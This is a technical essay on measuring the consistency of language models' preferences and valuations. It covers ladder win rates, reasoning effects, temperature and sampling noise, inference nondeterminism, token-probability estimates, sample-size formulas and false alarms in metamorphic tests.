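Across the 16 configurations, 59.5% of curves never decreased, the average R² was 0.932, and 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend. When the models chose directly between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

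These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A curve fails the headline score if it dips even once in six moves. If each move had an independent 92% chance of not dipping, only about 61% of curves would pass. Sampling noise alone will produce some small dips, which hardly lower R² and don't hide a trend.

The 97.3%, however, counts single answers. Each model answered 42 direct-comparison questions about each ladder, and the models got all 42 right in 817 of the 1,500 combinations of model and ladder (54%). So if one mistake counts as failure, the direct comparisons look no better than the indirect ones. The direct score was also likely to be high because the audit had already removed the ladders on which GPT-5.5 disagreed with the intended order.

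For some models a real gap remains. GPT-5.4 without reasoning answered all 42 direct questions correctly on 70 of the 100 ladders, yet only 41.3% of its curves never decreased. It usually picked the better of two steps when comparing them directly, but its choices often didn't reflect that order when the alternative was a different outcome. One likely reason is that two versions of the same outcome are nearly identical, so the improvement stands out. When the alternative is an alligator's life, a slight increase in happiness is a minor detail, and the wording may matter as much. In one example from MINT, the win rate of GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, fell twice against the alligator, including at step 4, where the plain original description follows the elaborate ones.

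Ajayi and colleagues also checked that a step's position on the ladder helps to predict the models' choices. They fitted a formula to 80% of the pairings and tested it on the rest. They compared pairings that the ladder option had won with pairings that it had lost, two at a time, and measured how often the formula gave the ladder option a higher probability of winning in the one it had won. The average was 91.8%, against 66.4% when they shuffled the steps. The models were clearly responding to the ladders, even where their curves dipped.

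The base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no training as an assistant, has the lowest headline score, 10.1%. MINT takes this as strong evidence that a base model is a blend of many personas, from which later training selects. I think the evidence is weaker than that, for two reasons.

The base model's win rates came from its token probabilities instead of counted answers. Counts out of 20 often tie, which lets a level stretch of a curve pass the check, but probabilities almost never do, so a level stretch shows tiny rises and falls and fails. The trend test counts only upward trends and found one in 87.4% of the base model's curves, which conflicts with an appendix that attributes the failures to a strong trend in the wrong direction.

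A fixed mixture of coherent personas wouldn't produce dips either. If every persona is at least as likely to pick A+ over X as to pick A over X, so is the mixture. To produce dips, the mixture would have to change with the wording of each step. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) makes a better case for mixtures, using options with no agreed order, such as jokes and moral dilemmas. Several consistent rankings of such options can combine into a circular one, as they can when people vote.

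### The top scorer's flat curves

Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest headline score, 80.1%, but also the lowest share of curves that trended upward, 58.0%. Ajayi and colleagues note that its curves were notably flat, even though it picked the better of two steps 98.2% of the time.

Of Opus's curves, 80.1% pass by never decreasing, but only 58.0% show a detectable trend. At least 22.1% of its curves, more than a quarter of those that pass, therefore do so without a detectable trend. If a curve had to meet both conditions, at most 58.0% of Opus's curves would pass. GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning scores 79.5% and 79.1% on the two conditions, so at least 58.6% of its curves would pass and Opus would lose first place.

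A sensible model can produce a flat curve. If the alternative is far better or far worse than anything on the ladder, the model gives the same answer at all seven steps, just as nearly any household would accept a tax of one dollar. The comparison then tests nothing, because the answer is obvious at every step. A model that always picks the first option also produces flat curves. The graded option wins exactly ten of 20 contests at every step, and the model scores 100%.

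Averaging over the two orders can also hide other problems. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Of 60 sets of choices, 60% fit a single ranking, but only 13% did when at least 90% of the choices on every pair had to agree with the ranking. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices departed from one, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when they averaged over orders and levels of severity, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same ranking. A tester who pools the two orders should therefore also report them separately.

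### Reasoning and model size

Six models ran in both modes. The table gives the percentage of curves in each case.

| Model | Never decreases, no reasoning | Never decreases, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
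| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning raised the headline score in five of the six models, with large gains in the GPT-5.4 family. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent. But in all six models it also lowered the share of curves with a trend, so part of the gain may come from curves that became flat. Flat curves are unlikely to explain the whole gain for GPT-5.4 Nano, whose headline score rose by 33 points while its trend score fell by nine.

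Larger models did not consistently do better. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 Mini beat both the smaller and the larger model in either mode, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might make values more coherent. In direct comparisons without reasoning, however, accuracy in the GPT-5.4 family rose with size, from 95.8% to 98.4% to 99.0%.

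Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species never decreased, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but the religion figure comes from a single ladder and the personal freedom figure from three.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

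In the 1970s, psychologists found a similar split between people's direct and indirect comparisons. For example, someone might take $14 for certain over an even chance of $30, but then say the gamble is worth $16 to them, which contradicts their choice. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) explains that researchers compare how many people choose the safer bet but value the riskier one more with how many do the opposite.

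A 2026 experiment ran this test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5, in 25,920 separate calls. In 28 pairs of gambles, one offered a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large one. In eight more pairs, one gamble dominated the other. The models' choices often disagreed with their own prices on the first 28 pairs, but rarely on the other eight.

Let c be the share of draws that choose the likely prize, and v the chance that the model prices it higher, with ties split evenly. If a choice and a pair of prices come from separate calls, the chance that they disagree is

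c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

With c = 0.8 and v = 0.35, the disagreement rate is 0.59. The average rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so these figures alone don't show a systematic fault. A better measure is the gap between c and v, here 0.45, which is the least disagreement possible however the answers are paired. The gap averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. Most of the disagreement followed the pattern seen in people, with the model choosing the likely prize but putting a higher price on the large one.

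The answer depends on how a model weighs probability and payoff only when the two conflict, and the weights seem to change with the question. A model can therefore pass every dominance check without having a stable rate at which it trades one attribute for another.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues had used a different score for curves in 2023. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for 50 quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-meter record, in each of five years from 2025 to 2040. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the forecasts are in the expected order and −1 when they are fully reversed, and scored each set as

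(1 − ρ)/2.

A score of 0 means the forecasts are in perfect order, and 1 means the order is completely reversed. If two neighboring forecasts out of five swap places, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.05, whether the forecast record worsens by a hundredth of a second or a whole second. Fluri and colleagues count scores above 0.2 as strong violations. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42% of questions and a mean score of 0.23, while GPT-4 had them on 16% and a mean score of 0.11.

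Unlike the never-decreasing score, this one penalizes flat stretches. Suppose a model predicts a record of 9.58 seconds for the first four years and 9.50 for the last. No predictions are in the wrong order, but with the usual treatment of ties ρ is 0.71 and the score is 0.15, three times as bad as the swap. This penalty makes little sense for sports records, which can stand for decades.

The bail experiment counted reversals. It used the records of 1,560 real suspects, with ten altered versions of each, five better and five worse, made by changing the seriousness of the charge or the number of earlier offenses. GPT-3.5-turbo then decided whether to grant bail. At temperature 0, its decision moved the wrong way for 78 suspects, or 5%. Most of these were moves to or from "undecided". A refusal became an approval when the record got worse in only three cases, and an approval became a refusal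 when the record got better in seven. Each suspect had ten comparisons, so the rate per comparison could be as low as 0.5%. Even so, no court could accept a system that might release a defendant because of an extra crime.

### Choosing a score

Where a single reversal would be unacceptable, as with bail, the tester should count reversals and say how many comparisons could have produced one. It also helps to separate out reversals that chance could explain. Ajayi and colleagues define a count that does this, though their results tables leave it out. It includes a fall between neighboring steps only if the 95% confidence intervals of the two win rates don't overlap. With 20 independent draws at each step, a fall from 20 wins to 13 would count, but a fall to 14 wouldn't. The pass mark also matters. Under the index in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model that sometimes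 picks the worse of two investments can still pass, because the rule depends on which one it is more likely to pick.

To check whether better designs generally win more often against the fixed alternative, a firm can use the Jonckheere–Terpstra test or the R² from a fit restricted to rising curves. As with scope tests, a significant trend can still be small, so the firm should also look at how much the win rate rises from the worst design to the best.

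If someone will act on the numbers, the size of a reversal matters most. Chawla and colleagues measure it for any three options ranked i, j, k from most to least preferred. The chance of choosing i over k should be at least as high as the chance of choosing i over j or j over k, and the score is the average shortfall:

max(max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ) − pᵢₖ, 0).

If a model picks i over j 70% of the time, j over k 80% and i over k only 60%, the shortfall is 0.2. In seven open-weight models, the shortfalls were larger than random noise around a single ranking could explain, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed.

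This rule is stricter than the ladder check. If a model picks A+ over A 98% of the time and A over X 60% of the time, it should pick A+ over X at least 98% of the time. A rise from 60% to only 70% would fall 28 percentage points short, even though the rate never drops. For valuations in money, Ford and colleagues fit a single set of values to all the answers and report the typical remaining error in dollars. A shopper can ignore a $5 error on a $1,000 laptop but not a $300 error, and a count of reversals would not distinguish the two.

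## How repeated sampling and temperature change the result

A drop in a win rate or the order of two stated prices can reflect a model's preferences or random variation in sampling. The amount of random variation depends on the temperature and on how many answers the tester collects.

### What temperature does to a price

Before picking each token, a language model gives every candidate i a score, zᵢ, known as its logit. At temperature T, the chance that it picks candidate i is

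pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. A smaller T stretches the differences between the scores, so the likeliest token gains at the expense of the rest, and as T approaches 0 its chance approaches 100%. A higher T evens out the chances.

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, $1,000 and $1,200, for each of two laptops, and each answer is a single token. At temperature 1, it answers $1,200 in 45% of draws for the basic laptop and in 49% for the better one. The formula then gives these averages:

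| Temperature | Basic laptop | Better laptop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.2 | $1,054 | $1,090 | $36 |
| 0.5 | $1,080 | $1,096 | $16 |
| 1 | $1,090 | $1,098 | $8 |
| 2 | $1,095 | $1,099 | $4 |

At temperature 0 the upgrade seems to make no difference, while at 0.2 the gap is more than four times as large as at 1. The logits are the same in every row, so lowering the temperature shifts the average as well as reducing the noise around it. Li, Fan and Hong, who priced their laptops at temperature 1, warn that a lower setting would reduce randomness but might introduce bias. Sun and Zhang saw such a bias when they had GPT-4o choose between Pampers diapers at 31 cents and Huggies at 30. GPT-4o chose Pampers more often, and temperatures below 1 widened the brand's lead, while temperatures above 1 narrowed it.

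Temperature 0 can even produce a reversal. For example, a model might always price the basic laptop at $1,100, and price the better one at $1,000 in 40% of draws, $1,300 in 30% and $1,400 in 30%. The better laptop has the higher average price, at $1,210, but its most likely price is $1,000, so at temperature 0 the model prices it $100 below the basic one.

Sampling at temperature 0 can also hide changes in a model's choices. In an example from Sun and Zhang, one price cut raises the chance of choosing Pampers from 49% to 51%, and another raises it from 1% to 49%. At temperature 0, only the first changes the model's answer, although the second changes the probability far more.

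Temperature has less effect on willingness to pay (WTP) when a tester infers it from the model's choices. Temperature divides every utility by T, so it changes the coefficients on a harbor view and on price by the same factor, which cancels when the tester divides one by the other to get WTP. This holds only if the model answers with a single token and its choices follow the logit formula. It doesn't apply at temperature 0, where the formula's randomness disappears.

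Reusens and colleagues asked their hotel questions at temperature 0 and, as a check, repeated them ten times at 0.7 with the rooms in each order. The WTP figures from temperature 0 were generally representative of those at 0.7. The ten runs agreed most closely for Gemini 3.1 Pro and least for Llama 3.3 70B, so a single run at 0.7 would be less reliable for Llama than for Gemini.

### One answer or the average of many

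Averaging reduces the luck in a comparison at a predictable rate. Write Δ for the true gap between two mean valuations, σ for the standard deviation of single answers, and n for the number of draws for each laptop. If the draws are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that the two averages come out in the wrong order is

Φ(−Δ√n / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

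The smallest step in the table of seven Lenovo laptops was $101. Li, Fan and Hong do not report a standard deviation for the answers in their case study or its appendix, so the calculation below assumes one of $300.

| Draws for each laptop | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.9% |
| 4,000 | Practically zero |

So a model could pass the test on 4,000 draws and still give the wrong order to 41% of users who ask once about each laptop. With a standard deviation of $100 the figure would be 24%, and with $600 it would be 45%. Wrong orderings are less common when the laptops differ more in value. The best of the seven was worth $1,010 more than the most basic, and at a standard deviation of $300 single answers would reverse those two about 1% of the time.

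The missing standard deviation matters much less for the averages, because the $6,000 cutoff limits how large the spread could be. In the most extreme case, where every answer is either $0 or $6,000, the $101 gap would still be about 1.7 times its typical sampling error. With any realistic spread, 4,000 draws are more than enough to put the means in order, but that doesn't establish how often a single user would see the right order.

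Fluri and colleagues discuss what to compare when repeated answers to a question form a range. A lenient test could accept the ranges if one value can be picked from each so that the values never move in the wrong direction. A stricter test would require both ends of the range to move in the right direction. Suppose a model's answers for the men's 100-meter record range from 9.50 to 9.55 seconds for 2025 and from 9.45 to 9.58 seconds for 2030. These answers pass the lenient test but fail the strict one, because the upper end of the range rises and a record can't get slower. Fluri and colleagues compared medians, which is a compromise between the two tests.

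For prices, the strict version requires the better laptop to be at least as likely as the other to get an answer above any given amount. The model with two possible answers meets this condition at temperature 1. Yet if a user asks once about each laptop, the better one gets the higher price 27% of the time and the lower price 23% of the time, and the two tie the rest of the time. This model is therefore almost no help to a shopper who asks once, though a firm can rely on its averages to rank designs.

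Newer models still vary from one answer to the next. For *A Demand-Side Benchmark for Consumer-Facing Construction Cost Questions*, Oga asked GPT-5.5 each of 20 home renovation questions five times at the default settings. Oga divided the largest sum of money mentioned in each answer by the smallest, and this ratio varied between runs on 19 of the 20 questions. The ratio mixes unit rates with project totals, so it doesn't measure how much any single price varied. Oga has a commercial interest in a rival pricing tool, but has published the raw answers.

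### When a rising curve seems to dip

Too few draws can also make a consistent model fail. Suppose a model's true chance of choosing the graded option rises over seven steps from 20% to 80%, ten points at a time. With 20 independent yes-or-no draws at each step, the observed win rates will never dip only about 19% of the time. If the true rates rise from 35% to 65%, five points at a time, the figure is about 4%, so a tester who counts any dip as a failure would wrongly fail this model about 96% of the time. For the steeper rise, 100 draws at each step would raise the pass rate to about 70%, and 400 to about 99%.

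Ajayi and colleagues found that 59.5% of curves passed their "deliberately unforgiving" never-decreasing score, far more than 19%. One reason is that many real curves stay near 0% or 100%, where repeated draws hardly vary. Another is that the trials ran at temperature 0. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, ten repeats in one order give no more information than one. The 20 draws at each step then amount to two, one for each order of the options, so the win rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

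Random sampling can't cause a dip in such a curve, so the calculation above doesn't apply, but the dip may still reflect only a tiny change in the model's preference. If a small change of wording lowers the model's chance of choosing the graded option from 51% to 49%, that option's wins in that order fall from ten out of ten to none, and its overall win rate drops by 50 points. Ten more repeats would give the same result, so the tester would need to read the probabilities or sample at a higher temperature to find out how close the choice was.

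The half-Yes cutoff that Alexander and Kling fixed before their second round of water-policy votes has a related weakness, because it rests on only ten votes at each tax. If the true chance of a Yes is 60% at each of three successive taxes, there is a 42% chance that at least one of them gets four or fewer Yes votes, and the model would seem to reach its limit too early. Their logit estimate uses all the votes, so it depends less on any one set of ten.

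### Measuring the noise by asking again

A tester can find out how much of a result comes from randomness by repeating the same question. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for the probability of an event, using four wordings of each question. They counted a strong violation when the highest and lowest answers differed by more than 20 percentage points, which happened for about 30% of questions. When they asked one wording four times instead, only 6% of questions had a gap that large. Randomness therefore explains less than a fifth of the strong violations, and the wording explains most of the rest.

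Fluri and colleagues used this control for paraphrases but not for quantities that should rise or fall over time. A tester could apply it to laptops by collecting two separate batches of answers about the same 8 GB laptop and comparing their averages. If the averages often differ by $80, an $80 gap between the 8 GB and 16 GB laptops is weak evidence that the extra memory raised the model's valuation.

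Chawla and colleagues use a statistical baseline instead. They calculate each item's average win rate against the others, then fit a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their averages. The curve can't fall as the gap grows, and it gives two items with equal averages a 50% chance each. It therefore shows roughly what a model with one ranking and some noise would do. A tester could simulate answers from such a curve, with the same number of draws as the real experiment, and treat the observed reversals as evidence of inconsistency only if they clearly outnumber the simulated ones.

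A higher temperature doesn't always produce more reversals. When Fluri and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.5, the share of forecasting questions with strong violations of the expected order fell from 42% to 26% for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 16% to 12% for GPT-4. In the bail experiment, the number of suspects with a reversal fell from 78 to 21 out of 1,560. The forecasts at 0.5 were medians of six answers, while those at 0 were medians of three, so the extra answers may account for some of the improvement. With only 50 questions, GPT-4's improvement amounts to two of them. Across all the forecasting checks, Fluri and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature.

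### What more draws can't fix

Extra draws bring the average closer to the model's long-run average answer to a prompt, but they don't correct for a misleading prompt. Each point on the inverted-U demand curve for groceries rested on 2,000 draws, and more would only have estimated the same wrong shape more precisely. Sun and Zhang found a smaller anomaly in their diaper experiment, which used 1,000 runs at each price. Demand for Pampers generally fell as the price rose, but it went up at 35 and 40 cents. They suggest that round numbers may affect the model differently because they are more common in text. Sampling luck is an unlikely explanation with that many runs.

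Repeated sampling also doesn't remove error caused by the wording of the question. Suppose that rewording a question typically shifts the gap between two laptops by $50, and that single answers have a standard deviation of $300. With 4,000 draws per laptop in one wording, the sampling error in the gap is only about $7, but the wording can still shift the result by $50. If the tester spreads the same 4,000 draws over 40 wordings, the total error falls to about $10. This works only if the wordings shift the gap in different directions. If they all imply that a laptop with 64 GB of memory is a workstation, averaging won't remove the error they share.

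Reusens and colleagues tried three paraphrases of their hotel prompt. The estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed fairly close together, those for GPT-4o spread further, and those for Llama 3.3 70B spread so widely that some attributes had negative values. When they drew a new random set of room pairs, Gemini's estimates again changed little, but one of GPT-4o's estimates for a higher floor dropped almost to zero. Only repeating the original 240 questions wouldn't have revealed this.

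Repeated draws also don't amount to a survey of consumers. Li, Fan and Hong welcome the model's randomness because they think it reflects the diversity of buyers. Reusens and colleagues treat the variation as noise around one set of preferences, which is the safer reading. Four thousand draws from one small Llama model can estimate its average answer to within a few dollars, but they can't show whether real shoppers would pay that amount. If the model's average for a laptop is $1,243 and customers would pay $900, the estimate will stay about $343 too high however many draws the firm takes.

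Whether a reversal is a contradiction also depends on which of the two readings applies. If each draw stood for a different shopper, a low price for the better laptop could come from a poor student and a high price for the basic one from a rich lawyer, without contradiction. The same two answers do contradict each other when the model acts as one adviser to one household.

### Temperature 0 in practice

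At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer every time, but commercial services often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, investigates the cause. According to msuiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the lab's researchers sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, which were all identical for the first 102 tokens before diverging.

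Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it starts with 10²⁰, subtracts 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The same additions in the same order always give the same result, so something must also change the order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server handles requests from many users in batches, and that the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Whether a model answers $1,000 or $1,200 can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

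The differences are tiny, so they change a token only when the top two candidates are almost tied. This should be rare when a model answers with a single letter. A model that first reasons for several hundred tokens has many more chances of a near tie, and one changed word can alter the rest of its reasoning. Temperature 0 therefore offers less protection against these changes in an experiment like the water-policy votes, where the models could reason freely, than in the hotel study.

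People who run an open model on their own server can remove this variation, but doing so slows the server. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, but its method reduced the server's token throughput by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of about 34% for a later version, which can also reproduce answers sampled at higher temperatures. Repeatability doesn't make an answer a better summary of the model's valuations. For example, a model that always prices both laptops at $1,000 at temperature 0 will still do so on a deterministic server.

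Some models don't let users set the temperature to 0, which is why Reusens and colleagues left out the GPT-5 family. Testing such a model requires using an available setting and taking enough draws to average out the variation. Excluding it would leave a gap in the evidence about models that people use.

Companies can also change the model behind an undated name, which is a risk for the water-policy votes too. Reusens and colleagues list a dated version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, but only a preview name for Gemini. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that providers make unannounced changes that alter the outputs. It recommends fixing the seed (the number that starts the random picks) and recording the provider's code for the current system configuration. Neither step guarantees the same answers later, so it also recommends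 saving the raw outputs.

### Reading the probabilities instead

Sun and Zhang avoid much of the sampling noise by recording the model's probabilities along with its answers. They look for the first token that settles the choice, which they call the pivot token. If a reply starts with "I would choose" and the next token is "P", the model has settled on Pampers. At that point, the probabilities of the tokens for Pampers, Huggies and "neither" show how likely each choice was. Write P(j) for the probability of the token for option j. The model belief in option j is its share of the total:

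b(j) = P(j) / Σₖ P(k),

where the sum covers only the options on offer. The words before the pivot token differ between runs, and so does b, so the tester averages it over several runs. Sun and Zhang prove that at temperature 1 this average approaches the same value as the share of runs in which the model chooses j. At other temperatures there is no such guarantee.

The saving comes from splitting the variance of a single choice into two parts:

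Var(choice) = Var(b) + average of b(1 − b).

Some of the variance between runs comes from the words before the pivot token, and the rest comes from the random sampling of the final choice. Reading the probabilities directly removes the variance from sampling the choice. In the diaper experiment, the variance was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for model belief, so a tester who counts choices would need about 24 times as many runs to estimate a market share equally well.

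Sun and Zhang ran GPT-4o 1,000 times at each of 16 Pampers prices, from 25 to 40 cents, and used 13 of the prices to estimate how strongly demand responds to price. To get within 10% of the full-data estimate with 95% confidence, they needed 93 runs per price using choices but only five using model belief. To get within 5%, they needed 383 and 16. With one run per price, the estimate averaged −8.75 using choices and −0.468 using model belief, compared with −0.463 from all the data. On GPT-5.2, they still needed fewer runs with model belief, but only by a factor of about six.

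The method will help little when a model reasons before it answers. If the reasoning has already determined the answer, b is close to 0 or 1 at the pivot token, so b(1 − b), the amount the method can remove, is close to 0. Many services also hide the reasoning or the probabilities. An open question about price has thousands of possible answers, often several tokens long, but the OpenAI service that Sun and Zhang used returned probabilities for at most 20 candidates at each position.

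Two shortcuts changed the result. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word answer, so that the pivot token always came first, demand fell more abruptly as the price rose. When they asked GPT-4o to state its probability of choosing each brand, it gave Pampers between 42% and 49% at every price, although its actual choices responded strongly to price. A tester relying on the stated probabilities would have concluded that the model was nearly insensitive to price.

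The probabilities are not perfectly stable either. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes how the numerical differences that make answers vary at temperature 0 also affect the probabilities of individual tokens. Sun and Zhang also found that model belief varied between runs at that setting. One reading of the probabilities is therefore not enough, even for a question with a one-token answer.

### How many draws to take and what to report

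To choose the number of draws, a tester needs to decide on the smallest gap worth detecting and estimate the spread of single answers, for example from a pilot of about 50 draws per option. The formula for the chance of a wrong order then gives the number of draws for each option:

n = 2(zσ/Δ)²,

where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false reversal and 2.326 for a 1% chance. With a gap of $101 and a standard deviation of $300, this comes to 48 draws for 5% and 96 for 1%. For a gap of $20, a 1% chance requires about 2,400 draws, because halving the gap quadruples the number. For yes-or-no answers, σ is at most 0.5, so detecting a difference of 10 percentage points with a 1% chance of a false reversal takes at most 271 draws at each step.

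These figures are for one comparison, but a chain of seven laptops has six. If every gap were as small as $101, a tester would need about 150 draws per laptop to keep the chance of any false reversal below 1%. The tester should also fix the number of draws in advance, because someone who keeps sampling until the prices fall into the right order will eventually pass many models that should fail.

A report should give the exact model name, test dates, temperature and number of draws, and say which answers the tester discarded. It should also give the standard deviation of the answers and the share of single-answer pairs that came out reversed. Testers can often calculate that share from answers they already have. Li, Fan and Hong, for example, kept all 4,000 answers for each laptop in their larger sets for resampling, and could have used them to calculate how often a shopper who asks once would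 see the better laptop priced lower.

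## False alarms and undeserved passes

Even when a tester has taken enough draws to rule out chance, a reversal is evidence of a mistake only if the expected relation really holds. Suppose a buyer would truly pay at least as much for laptop x as for laptop y, but the model values x at d dollars less than y. Write v for the buyer's true values. Then

[V(y) − v(y)] + [v(x) − V(x)] = d + [v(x) − v(y)] ≥ d,

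so at least one of the two answers is off by d/2 or more. If a model prices a 16 GB laptop $150 below an 8 GB one, it has mispriced one of them by at least $75.

A reversal doesn't show which answer is wrong, so it doesn't show how to repair them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

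A pass rules out only this kind of error, and the answers can still be wrong by any amount. Prices of $7,000 and $8,500 for the two laptops would pass.

### How many alarms are real

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni tested three language models, found an average failure rate of 18%, and checked by hand whether the failures were genuine. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), they judged that 62% of the violations they examined were real faults. Their paper *LLMORPH* (2025) reports that the rate of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

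Their publications give different totals for the violations they examined. The main study reports 967 in its results section but 937 in its introduction, and both *LLMORPH* and Terragni's later article repeat 937. The sample design makes 967 more plausible. They took up to three violations from each of 108 combinations of task and relation on each of three models, for a maximum of 972. A few relations almost never failed, which could easily explain a shortfall of five. A shortfall of 35 would require at least 12 of the 324 sets of three to be incomplete.

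This design gives equal weight to relations that rarely fail and relations that fail constantly, so 62% is not the share of all failures that were real. The extremes of the range may also come from few cases, since each pairing of task and relation supplied at most nine violations.

The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. One relation introduced a spelling mistake that should not have changed the answer, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. When asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model could answer "son" or "successor", and the software counted these two correct answers as a contradiction.

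Three of the sentiment relations were directional. For example, putting nouns and adjectives in capital letters should make the sentiment stronger. This relation failed 21% of the time, and Cho and colleagues list it among those with many failures and few false alarms.

Repeating a test doesn't reliably separate real faults from false alarms, because a badly written question can cause the same false alarm each time. Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test nine times. In their sample, 21% of the real faults appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad input.

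### False alarms in valuations

Sums of money are easier to compare than sentences, so a check on valuations should avoid most false alarms of the "son" or "successor" kind. Software can still misread an answer, for example by recording a monthly installment as the full price.

The tester can also create a reversal by discarding answers. Suppose a model always values the basic laptop at $1,900, and values the better one at $1,800 in half the draws and $2,200 in the other half. The better laptop has the higher mean, at $2,000. If the tester drops every answer above $2,000 as an outlier, the better laptop's mean falls to $1,800, below the basic laptop's $1,900.

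Most of the risk of a false alarm comes from the change to the product. Some buyers dislike what the tester assumes is better. For example, a traveler who is afraid of heights will pay less for a room on the 30th floor. An improvement can also suggest a problem with the product. New airbags can lower the value of a used car because they suggest that it has been in a crash. When the tester changes the price instead, the model may fill in other unstated details differently.

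A follow-up question can test this explanation. If the car's valuation recovers when the prompt says the airbags came from a routine recall, the model was responding sensibly to what the original description implied. If the reversal remains, a mistake becomes more likely.

### Checking the tests before using them

Ludwick and Hsiao built SANE to generate tests for models that grade texts, and to screen those tests before use. An AI agent, here Claude Opus 5, reads the grader's instructions, its code and some sample texts. The agent lists what the grader must be able to detect, then writes recipes that each specify a change to a text and the expected effect on its score. For a toxicity grader, the agent listed insults without swear words. It took a neutral summary about a neighborhood energy program and added a sentence comparing a residents' association to a daycare room, which should not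 lower the toxicity score.

Three separate judgments by GPT-5.2, decided by majority, then settle each of three questions:

- Does the recipe fit what the grader is meant to measure?
- Does the new text actually make the intended change?
- Does the expected relation apply to this particular pair of texts?

The agent wrote 133 recipes for five graders, and 81% passed the first question. Of the test cases generated from those, 71% made the intended change, and the relation applied to 99% of the ones that did. Multiplying the three rates gives 57%, so about 43% of potential tests were unfit for use. The step that failed most often was writing the changed text, which is consistent with the main cause of false alarms in the earlier audit.

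After screening, 77 recipes had enough valid cases, and 31 of those exposed at least one fault. Some of these faults may be noise, because Ludwick and Hsiao ran each grader only once per text and a single failure among up to ten cases was enough to count as a fault. No human checked GPT-5.2's judgments.

For a pair of laptops, a tester should ask the same three questions: whether this buyer wants more of the attribute, whether the two descriptions differ only in that attribute, and whether the better laptop is still better in this case. A person could answer them by hand for a few hundred pairs.

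### What every ordering test leaves open

Suppose we replace each valuation V(x) with g(V(x)), where g is any increasing function, so that a > b always gives g(a) > g(b). If V(x) ≥ V(y), then g(V(x)) ≥ g(V(y)), so every pair that passed still passes. If V(x) < V(y), then g(V(x)) < g(V(y)), so every reversal remains. The two sets of valuations therefore get identical results on every test of order.

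The mean valuations of the seven Lenovo laptops ran from $790 to $1,800. Doubling them gives $1,580 to $3,600, and spacing them $1 apart in the same order could give $1,001 to $1,007. Both sets pass perfectly, but a firm using the first would charge far too much, and a firm using the second would treat every upgrade as almost worthless. This problem also arose in practice, when water-policy models passed despite giving values several times the human ones.

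Other consistency tests can detect some of these distortions. An adding-up test would detect the $1 spacing, because the values of separate upgrades wouldn't sum to the value of all of them together, except by coincidence. It would miss the doubling, since 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Comparing the model's choices with its stated prices would also miss the doubling if the model doubled its values when choosing what to buy.

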